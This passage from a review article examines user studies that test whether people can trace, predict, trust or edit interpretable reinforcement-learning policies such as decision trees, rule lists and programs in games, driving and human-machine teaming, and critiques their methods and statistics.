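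Participants rated the tree and the rule list significantly higher than the network (analysis of variance, F(2,28) = 19.12, where a value near 1 would suggest no difference between the formats). They also finished the five predictions significantly faster with the tree and the list. The test of speed ranks the three formats by each participant's times and measures how well the rankings agree. Its statistic was 26, out of a maximum of 30 for 15 participants and three formats, so the order was nearly the same for everyone.

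The tree had the larger advantage over the network in the ratings (t = 6.02, against 4.24 for the list), while the list had the larger advantage in time (z = −5.23, against −4.07 for the tree). Silva and colleagues don't report a direct comparison between the tree and the list, so this reversal may be due to chance. If it is real, people were fastest with the list but rated the tree higher.

The two hypotheses concerned only ratings and times. The participants made 75 predictions with each format, but neither the main text nor the appendix reports how many were correct. Guessing could therefore also explain the faster times, since it is quick, and on cart-pole a guess is right half the time. The tree and the list were probably also easier to trace correctly, but the published results don't show this.

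Silva and colleagues reduced the network's weights to two possible values to make the arithmetic easier and less frustrating. Nobody had trained the network to run in that form, and they report no return for it, whereas the tree and the list were real policies from their experiments. The simplification should have helped the network, so the other two formats' lead is more convincing. After the questionnaire, participants saw the full network and consistently said they would have given up if they had had to use it.

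According to the appendix, the full network had no hidden layer and no activation functions. That would make it a linear policy much like the equation above, with only eight weights connecting four features to two actions. The study therefore gives some direct evidence that people find small trees easier to use than linear policies, a claim that other policy papers support mainly by citing essays and position papers. It can't show how a large tree compares with a small network.

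The size of the participants' tree is also unclear. According to the appendix, the best cart-pole tree had two leaves, and therefore a single test. The appendix also includes a full cart-pole tree with two redundant tests, which must be a different, larger tree. The main text shows a version without the redundant tests, and the description of the study doesn't specify which version participants received. Working through the two redundant tests would have taken participants extra time, even though both versions give the same actions.

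### One tree and four questions

Qian and colleagues limited their study to one game and one tree to reduce the burden on participants. After making four predictions, the 50 participants rated their trust in the tree from 1 (would not rely on its decisions at all) to 5 (would fully rely on them).

The paper presents the answers, times and trust ratings as charts but gives no averages for them in the text. It concludes that the method preserves "human comprehensibility and trust". A reader needs something to compare the results with to judge that conclusion.

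Guessing is the only baseline for accuracy. The agent uses four of the game's nine actions, so a participant who picks one of those four at random is right a quarter of the time. A higher score would show that participants got some information from the tree, but not that a tree is a good format. Times and trust ratings have no baseline, so nobody could tell whether an average answer time of 30 seconds, for example, was fast for this policy.

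Qian and colleagues had already fitted a linear equation and a logistic regression to the same agent, so they could easily have compared the formats by giving each one to a third of the participants. They leave this comparison to future work and acknowledge that one game and one policy are a narrow basis.

Their methods section also describes a different kind of comparison, in which participants watch paired clips of the original agent and the interpretable policy and rate their trust in each, but the account of the experiment mentions only the rating of the tree. Even with both ratings, the study would measure only how much people trust a policy. To test whether that trust is justified, the researchers would have to check whether participants trust the policy more in the situations where it plays well.

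Participants also probably did not use the published tree, because the values in the four questions fit an older one, as the section on features noted. The questions give values only for Features 2, 4 and 12, so a participant could not answer the published tree's first test, which is on Feature 13. The answers are evidence about the published tree only if the appendix lists the wrong values for the questions.

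Qian and colleagues cut the trees they printed for participants to three tests per path to make them readable, but calculated return and fidelity with the full trees. A participant could therefore follow a printed tree correctly and still give a different action from the full tree.

They credit the prediction task to the 2025 study that ran policies as plain programs, although that study had no participants.

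### Ratings without predictions

In their 2024 paper on tree programs for Atari games, Kohler and colleagues showed 19 practitioners four policies for Pong: the researchers' own Python program, polynomial equations from a method called INSIGHT, rules from SCoBots, and logic rules from a method called NUDGE. The practitioners rated from 0 to 10 how explainable and interpretable each policy was, how much they trusted it, and how easily they could correct it. The researchers did not ask them to predict anything.

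The Python program came first on all four scales, with NUDGE second. The scores appear only in a chart, and the text reports no test of whether the program's lead could be due to chance.

The questionnaire had participants look at all four policies, with the note "You do not have to carefully read them". Participants then rated whether they could follow how the policy uses each element of the state, and whether they could check that it selects the right action for the right reasons. They estimated these abilities without attempting either task, so the ratings measure a first impression of each policy.

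A first impression may be enough to reject the polynomial policy, because few people would want to calculate its actions by hand. It computes four intermediate quantities from long weighted sums of the positions in the last four observations, raises sums to powers, and combines the results into a score for each action. A glance is less reliable for the Python program and the logic rules, because readers can miss a strange test in a familiar-looking format. Machine-learning practitioners often read Python, so they may find the program easier than other people would.

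Trust ratings are especially weak evidence here because a high average doesn't show whether anyone noticed a flaw in the program. The Pong program printed in the paper contains the test on the opponent's paddle that made policies fail when the opponent stood still. Anyone who checked that the program chose actions "for the correct reasons" should have objected to this test.

The form identified policies by number, which should have limited favouritism towards the researchers' own method. It also required participants' names, which could have made them more polite. Kohler and colleagues call the study limited and recommend a more diverse group of participants, including people from outside machine learning.

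### Programs that describe a neuron

Tracing can also have an outcome other than an action. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation*, extract short logic programs from networks that control robots, as follows:

1. They run the network and record the state and the response of each neuron in one layer.
2. For each neuron, they fit a tree that predicts its response from the state.
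3. They turn each path of this tree into a program, which is a list of conditions joined by "and".
4. They train a classifier to infer the path from the neuron's response alone, because the true state may be unknown when the robot is working.

In HalfCheetah, the simulated running robot, one neuron's response rises and falls with the phases of the gait. Another peaks when the robot lands too early or starts to flip forwards. From a program for this second neuron, a reader can learn that the network is responding to a possible fall, but not how much force the robot will apply to its legs, which also depends on the other neurons and how the network combines them. A person who reads the program correctly has predicted the neuron's response, but the network does several more calculations before it produces the next action.

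The inferred program may also describe the wrong situation. Wang and colleagues calculated the share of conditions in the inferred programs that were true of the robot's actual state. Depending on the type of network, this share was 48% to 59% in HalfCheetah and 24% to 47% for a simple pendulum. A reader could therefore understand every condition and still misunderstand what the robot is doing. Programs from different neurons can also contradict each other, for example if one requires a quantity to be at most 3 and another requires at least 4.

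These errors matter when size is used as a proxy, because a short program can be quick to read and still be false. In their main experiments, Wang and colleagues count the paths per neuron, the conditions per path and the new symbols that a program introduces, because Lage and colleagues had linked these counts to people's response times and satisfaction. The network with the shortest programs in HalfCheetah averaged about four paths per neuron and two conditions per path. Its inferred programs were also the most accurate, but 41% of their conditions were still false.

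### What a correct trace proves

Participants who trace a policy correctly can follow its instructions while looking at it. This is Lipton's practical sense of simulatability, and it is worth testing. If many participants get the action wrong while looking at the tree, it isn't simulatable for them, even if it has few leaves.

People can follow a tree to an action without knowing what the tree is for. In the braking tree from the section on path length, an experimenter could replace "alarm", "fast" and "wet" with A, B and C, and call the two actions 1 and 2. Participants could still trace any state to its action, perhaps a little more slowly, but they couldn't explain why the cart brakes or even tell that the tree is about a cart. The MsPacman tree already has this problem because its features and actions are numbered rather than named.

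Even with clear names, participants can find the right action and give the wrong reason. With the smaller braking tree, a participant might say that the cart brakes because the alarm is off and the cart is fast on a wet track, although the alarm condition is redundant on this path. Asking "Would the cart still brake if the alarm came on?" could reveal the mistake. Neither Silva and colleagues nor Qian and colleagues describe such a question.

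Tracing with the tree in view also doesn't test memory, and an operator who supervises a controller may not have time to look up each decision. To test whether people have learned the policy, researchers would have to take the tree away and ask for more predictions in new states. People who have grasped that the cart-pole tree always pushes towards the side on which the pole leans will do well, while those who followed the branches mechanically may have to guess.

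Finally, people may predict correctly without using the tree, as language models can. Anyone who guesses that the cart should move towards the side on which the pole leans would score 100% on the one-test cart-pole tree. A control group that predicts actions without seeing the policy would show how much people already know. If the control group scored 90% and the group with the tree scored 95%, seeing the tree would have raised accuracy by only five percentage points.

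For MsPacman, by contrast, the control group could do little better than guess, because the numbers for Features 2, 4 and 12 mean nothing without the tree. All of the improvement would come from the tree, but participants who had it would still know nothing about how the agent avoids ghosts. A large gain over the control group therefore shows that people used the tree, but researchers still need questions about reasons to learn whether they understood it.

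Researchers can partly separate these explanations by including states where general knowledge gives the wrong answer, such as those in the narrow band from the first section. Silva and colleagues used five sample states per format, and a reader can't interpret even a perfect score without knowing whether any of those states went against intuition.

### The effect of tree size

None of these studies gave participants the same tree policy in several sizes, so they can't show whether fewer leaves make a policy easier to predict. Silva and colleagues compared formats, Qian and colleagues used a single tree, and the four policies that Kohler and colleagues compared differ in notation, features and return as well as length.

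Silva and colleagues trained trees with 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 leaves and lists with 1 to 32 rules, which could be used to test how a policy's size affects people's answers. But trees of different sizes often behave differently, and people may find one behaviour more intuitive than another. A cleaner experiment would keep the behaviour fixed. The one-test and four-leaf versions of the cart-pole tree choose the same action in every state, so any difference in people's answers would come from the way the policy is written. The balanced tree and the rule list for the eight forces both have eight leaves, so comparing them in the same way could separate the effect of path length from that of leaf count.

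To detect an effect on errors, such an experiment would have to be much larger than the existing ones. If participants gave 97.6% correct answers with a small tree, as they did in the classify task of the animal survey, and 95% with a large one, researchers would need about 820 independent answers for each tree size to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. Silva and colleagues collected 75 per format, and Qian and colleagues collected 200 in total.

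## Experiments in which people predict behaviour over time or work with the controller

A person may be able to trace how a policy chooses each action and still not know what the controller will do over the next ten seconds. Its later actions depend on how the environment responds to earlier ones, and the policy doesn't describe those responses.

### One rule, three drives

Take an invented rule for a self-driving car that makes one decision per second:

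```
Is a car less than 35 m ahead in this lane?
|-- yes: Is a car within 10 m in the left lane?
|        |-- yes: SLOW DOWN by 5 m/s
|        |-- no:  MOVE LEFT
|-- no:  KEEP SPEED
```

The car drives at 30 m/s, and a slower car 50 m ahead drives at 20 m/s. The gap shrinks by 10 m per second, so after two seconds it is 30 m and the second test comes into play. The left lane may be empty. It may also contain a faster car, which drives at 35 m/s and starts 15 m behind, or a driver who stays level with the car whatever its speed. The rule then produces three different drives:

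| Second | Left lane empty | Faster car passes | Driver stays alongside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Keep 30 m/s | Keep 30 m/s | Keep 30 m/s |
| 1 | Keep 30 m/s | Keep 30 m/s | Keep 30 m/s |
| 2 | Move left | Slow to 25 | Slow to 25 |
| 3 | Keep 30 m/s | Slow to 20 | Slow to 20 |
| 4 | Keep 30 m/s | Move left | Slow to 15 |
| 5 | Keep 30 m/s | Keep 20 m/s | Slow to 10 |
| 6 | Keep 30 m/s | Keep 20 m/s | Keep 10 m/s |

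In the third drive, the car ends up driving slowly, at 10 m/s, while the road ahead clears, because no leaf of the tree has acceleration as its action. A reader who knows the distances at a given second can work out the action for that second. To predict a whole column in advance, the reader also has to guess what the driver on the left will do. The tracing experiments in the previous section avoided this difficulty by giving participants every state.

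### A driving policy in four formats

Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024), in *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, tested predictions of this kind on a simulated three-lane highway. They recruited 231 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant received the same driving policy in one of four formats:

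- a decision tree;
- basic text, a paragraph that puts the tree into words;
- simplified text, with plainer wording and indentation;
- a program made of if-else statements.

The tree is complete and has a depth of three, so it has seven tests and eight leaves. Since every format has the same content, the number of rules can't explain any difference between the groups.

The experiment ran as follows:

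1. Participants watched a one-minute video of the car. In one version it reached a finish line, and in the other it crashed. The same policy drove the car in both.
2. They watched four eight-second clips. After each one they chose the car's next sequence of actions from five options, such as "move right and speed up", and rated their confidence.
3. They made the same four predictions again, this time with the policy in front of them.
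4. They filled in a questionnaire about usefulness, ease of use, attitude, trust and whether they would want to use such an explanation.

The main measure was a score that compares the two rounds:

score = sum of (confidence × result) with the policy − sum of (confidence × result) without it

The result is +1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one. Confidence runs from 0.2 ("not confident at all") to 1 ("extremely confident") in steps of 0.2, so the score can range from −8 to 8.

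Suppose a participant first gets two clips right, with confidences of 0.4 and 0.6, and two wrong, with 0.6 and 0.8. Her first total is 0.4 + 0.6 − 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.4. With the policy, she gets three right, with 0.8, 0.6 and 0.8, and one wrong, with 0.4, for a total of 1.8. Her score is the difference, 1.8 − (−0.4) = 2.2.

A second participant gives the same answers both times, two right and two wrong. If his confidence in the right answers rises from 0.4 to 1 and his confidence in the wrong ones falls from 0.8 to 0.2, his total rises from −0.8 to 1.6. His score is therefore 2.4, which is higher than hers, although he predicted no more clips correctly the second time. This makes the number of correct answers a useful check on the score, and Tambwekar and Gombolay report both.

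### Better predictions with the tree, better ratings for text

Participants predicted the car's behaviour best with the tree. After adjusting for the number of clips they got right in the first round, participants with the simplified text got about 1.26 fewer of the four second-round clips right than the tree group, and those with the basic text got about 1.14 fewer. The tree group's score was 2.52 points higher than the simplified-text group's, and the program group's score was 1.41 points higher than the simplified-text group's.

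The tree's advantage over the program is less certain. Tambwekar and Gombolay compare each with the simplified text but don't test them directly against each other. Their estimates differ by 1.10 points. If the standard error of this difference is about 0.56, as in the other comparisons, the difference is about twice its standard error, which is around the usual threshold for statistical significance.

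Participants, however, rated the simplified text as more useful than either the tree or the program. The paper describes this as a preference for text on usability, but the tree was not rated significantly lower than either text on ease of use, though the program was. One participant called the program "functionally useless" for the task, and another complained that it made them doubt their first choice. Trust ratings did not differ significantly between formats.

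Computing experience changed these results, though it is hard to tell by how much. Only 46 participants reported having any. Among people with little experience, the tree's lead over the simplified text was 2.16 points smaller and the program's was 1.44 points smaller. It is unclear from the main text whether the tree's overall lead of 2.52 points is for experienced participants or an average over all participants. If it is for experienced participants, as it would be under a common way of setting up such a regression, the tree led by only 0.36 points among everyone else, and the program had no lead. If it is an average, the tree still led by about 2.1 points among the inexperienced.

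In an earlier preprint on the same experiment, *Specifying and Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Policies through Simulatable Machine Learning*, Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues (2022) found a similar pattern in the number of correct answers. The two text groups got 1.26 and 1.14 fewer clips right than the tree group, but these gaps were 1.01 and 1.04 clips smaller among people with little computing experience. The tree may therefore have helped mainly the fifth of participants who knew something about computing.

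A bad first impression from seeing the car crash worsened people's attitude to the explained car. The questionnaire measured attitude with statements such as "Using this explainable agent would be a pleasant experience". The crash didn't significantly affect people's prediction scores or their ratings of usefulness, ease of use and intention to use.

### What the driving study leaves mixed together

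Participants in this study may have predicted wrongly because they misread the policy, or because they read it correctly but misjudged the traffic. Also asking for the immediate action, with all distances given, would have helped to separate these two causes. Some people may never have used the explanation. One participant given text preferred to rely on the video, so part of the tree's lead could come from people being more willing to look at a diagram than to read a paragraph.

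Participants also saw the same clips twice, and no group repeated the predictions without a policy, so some of the improvement could come from the second viewing. The study therefore can't show how much better people predict with a tree than with no policy, but it can still compare formats, because every group saw the clips twice.

An online worker wrote the policy used in the prediction study, so it did not come from reinforcement learning. Tambwekar and colleagues had shown workers pictures and a description of the highway, then asked them to write driving policies by filling in a blank tree of up to 15 boxes from a fixed list of tests and actions. The researchers picked one of the largest of the 200 resulting highway policies. Its tests were therefore in an order that made sense to the person who wrote it. A learned policy can contain tests that nobody would think of, like the mixed-axis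 comparisons in the Seaquest program, and participants might predict such a policy less well. Because the study used only one policy, it also can't show whether a four-leaf tree would have been easier to predict or a 16-leaf tree harder.

### Explaining what an action leads to

A tree gives the present conditions for an action but not what the action makes possible later. In the second drive above, the conditions for slowing down are that one car is close ahead and another is alongside. A more helpful explanation might be that slowing down lets the faster car pass, which frees the left lane for overtaking.

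*Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proposes a way to generate such explanations automatically. It builds on a study in which 30 people watched agents play the strategy game StarCraft II, predicted their next actions and explained the behaviour in their own words. Many of the 240 explanations referred to a future action that depended on the current one. For example, one participant wrote that the player would train marines right away to have an army and be able to attack.

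Psychologists call this pattern an opportunity chain: A enables B, and B causes C. In the paper's everyday example, water from a storm enables ice to form, and somebody slips on the ice the next day. The method builds such explanations from three parts:

1. A decision tree represents the agent's policy and supplies the conditions behind the current action. It also supports answers to "why not" questions about other actions.
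2. A causal model connects actions to their effects and to the agent's goals.
3. A recurrent neural network, a type that processes sequences, predicts the later action that the current one enables.

In a test with 90 people and three scenarios (combat, search and rescue, and building with a person), the combined explanations helped participants predict the agent's behaviour better and satisfied them more than two existing kinds did.

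This supports the idea that people need more than the rule for the current action, but it is only indirect evidence about trees. The method combines the tree with a causal model and a prediction of the future, and any of the three could have produced the gain. The explanations can also contain errors that don't arise when people read a tree policy directly. The tree may disagree with the agent it represents, and the neural network may predict a later action that never happens.

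### Knowing what a partner will do

A person who works alongside a controller has to predict its behaviour while doing other work. Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues studied this in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (2022), using Minecraft, a game in which players collect materials and build with them. A person and a computer-controlled partner had to build a house of 89 parts. The partner could collect materials and craft some items, but only the person could build.

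Two decision trees controlled the partner, each with four leaves and a depth of two. The first classified the person's activity as building, chopping or crafting, and the second used that classification to choose the partner's action. The second tree changed over five phases of the game. The researchers designed all the trees by hand.

In the first experiment, 48 people watched about ten minutes of play under each of three conditions: no explanation, a short status phrase such as "Chop Birch Wood", or the trees with the current path highlighted. Every two minutes, the researchers interrupted the game with multiple-choice questions at three levels of what they call situational awareness:

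| Level | What the questions covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | What the person and the partner are doing now | No significant difference |
| Comprehension | What the partner can do and which features its policy uses | Trees best, then status phrase, then no explanation |
| Projection | What the partner will do next, what it would do in a changed situation, and what would produce a desired action | Trees better than no explanation |

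The third level comes closest to understanding a policy's behaviour over time, and only the trees produced a significant improvement over no explanation. This level also includes the "what would have to change" questions that the tracing studies left out. This kind of test normally blanks the screen during the questions, which makes it harder than following a tree that stays visible.

### Faster novices and slower experts

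The second experiment tested whether explanations help people complete the task. Thirty people who had each played Minecraft for at least 20 hours built the house once under each condition, and Paleja and colleagues measured how long each build took. The researchers told participants that they would play with three different partners, but the program was the same each time.

Participants had first built the house alone. Their times fell into two clusters, so the researchers split them into 17 "experts" and 13 "novices". The labels refer to speed at Minecraft, not to knowledge of decision trees. The two groups reacted differently:

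- Novices finished faster with the status phrase than with no explanation. They were also faster with the phrase than with the trees, which gave them no significant benefit.
- Experts finished more slowly with explanations than without.
- Experts were also slower when the display included both trees than when it showed only the one that chose the partner's action.

This is probably because a player can read a status phrase at a glance, while a tree takes several seconds that could be spent building. Paleja and colleagues suggest that the experts already had a good idea of what a helpful partner would do, so they learned little from the time they spent reading. The split into novices and experts was based on the data after the fact, and the groups are small, so the exact pattern needs to be replicated.

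Participants' opinions again differed from their performance. As a whole, they rated the partner with visible trees as more intelligent than the one without explanations and felt closer to it, even though the trees made nobody measurably faster.

Different people took part in the two experiments, so the results don't show whether better awareness makes someone a better or worse teammate. The researchers kept the experiments separate so that the questions wouldn't interrupt the timed work. Designers can still conclude that a tree that helps someone study a controller beforehand may distract them if it is on the screen during the job. Like the driving study, these experiments did not vary the size of the tree.

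### Rewriting a partner's tree

In *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024) moved the reading of the tree to the breaks between rounds and let some participants change it. Fifty people played Overcooked-AI, a cooking game in which two players prepare and serve soups for a shared score. Each person played four rounds in each of two kitchens. In one, a barrier forced the players to pass items to each other. In the other, they could work separately, but soups with mixed ingredients earned more.

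These trees came from reinforcement learning, unlike the Minecraft trees. Training started with 256 leaves. Afterwards the researchers removed every branch that no state could reach, for example because a test higher up had already determined the result of a later one. This left two leaves for the first kitchen and three for the second. Each leaf held probabilities for high-level actions such as "get an onion", because trees with one fixed action per leaf had not performed as well in training.

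The researchers assigned ten people to each condition:

| Between rounds, the participant | The partner |
|---|---|
| Could edit the tree and then saw the result | Changed as the participant wished |
| Saw the tree after five minutes of automatic retraining | Changed if retraining had improved it |
| Saw the tree | Stayed the same |
| Saw nothing | Stayed the same, with the same tree |
| Saw nothing | Neural network |

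Comparing the third and fourth conditions best tests whether seeing the tree helps, because the partner is the same in both. Participants who saw the tree did not score measurably higher, but this doesn't rule out a moderate benefit. With ten people per group, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least about 1.3 standard deviations, which is very large. The policy also had only two or three leaves, so players could learn most of what the diagram showed by playing a round or two.

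Editing did help in the second kitchen. In the last round, when Paleja and colleagues told participants to aim for their best score, those who could edit the tree scored significantly higher than those who could only look at it. The editing group's scores also improved over the four rounds. In the first kitchen, no group improved significantly.

The neural network was the best partner overall. In the first kitchen, people who played with it scored higher than all four tree groups. In the second, they outscored the three groups that couldn't edit the tree, but their lead over the group that could was not significant. We can learn little about readability from this comparison, because the network was a much stronger player from the start. With simulated partners, it had averaged 403 points to the tree's 315 in the first kitchen, and 295 to 171 in the second. Two simple hand-written programs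 that shared ingredients scored 408 in the second kitchen, well above the human teams in every condition.

Editing a policy demands more of a reader than predicting its behaviour. A participant has to decide what the partner does badly, find the test or leaf responsible, and foresee how a change will affect the teamwork. A higher score doesn't prove that the participant did all of this, because they could have improved the policy by trial and error over the four rounds. Across the conditions, people who were familiar with decision trees improved more in the second kitchen. Usability ratings for the editing tool also varied widely, with a mean of 58 and a standard deviation of 28. Some people could apparently use a readable policy better than others, even when it had only a few leaves.

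### Who finds the fault

Finding a fault in a policy is a demanding test of understanding because the reader doesn't know in advance which state to trace. It is also one of the main reasons to want a readable policy. In the published examples, nearly all the readers who found faults were the researchers who built the policy.

Kohler and colleagues themselves found and replaced the test on the opponent's paddle in their Pong program. Besides the printed program, they had evidence from a modified game, where the fault lowered the score. They did not ask the practitioners in their survey to find or correct a fault.

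Their other edit added a rule that makes the submarine in Seaquest surface with a diver on board. In Pong, a reader could point to a test that shouldn't be there, but the fault in Seaquest was a missing rule, which a reader can notice only by knowing what good play requires or by watching the game. The driving rule at the start of this section has the same kind of fault. All of its tests and actions look sensible, and the lack of an action for speeding up becomes obvious only when someone follows the car for several seconds.

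In other cases, reading the policy was not enough to understand it. Bastani and colleagues needed a verification tool to find the flaw in their 31-node Pong tree. Shahnazari and colleagues described a purpose for an Acrobot rule that has no effect, so researchers can evidently misread even a very short policy of their own.

An outside expert spotted a problem in the child-welfare model that Zytek and colleagues studied. The expert questioned the effect of missing birth dates, knowing what that feature meant. The model predicted case outcomes and was not a controller, but the example suggests that knowledge of the subject may matter more than the number of rules for finding faults.

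The cooking study comes closest to a fault-finding test with outsiders, since its participants had no part in building the policy and their edits raised the team's score. But the researchers hadn't planted a fault, so they couldn't count how many people found one. A direct test would give outsiders policies with a wrong feature or a missing rule and ask them to find and repair the fault. It would also have to include sound policies, because someone who objects to every condition in a policy will also object to all the wrong ones.
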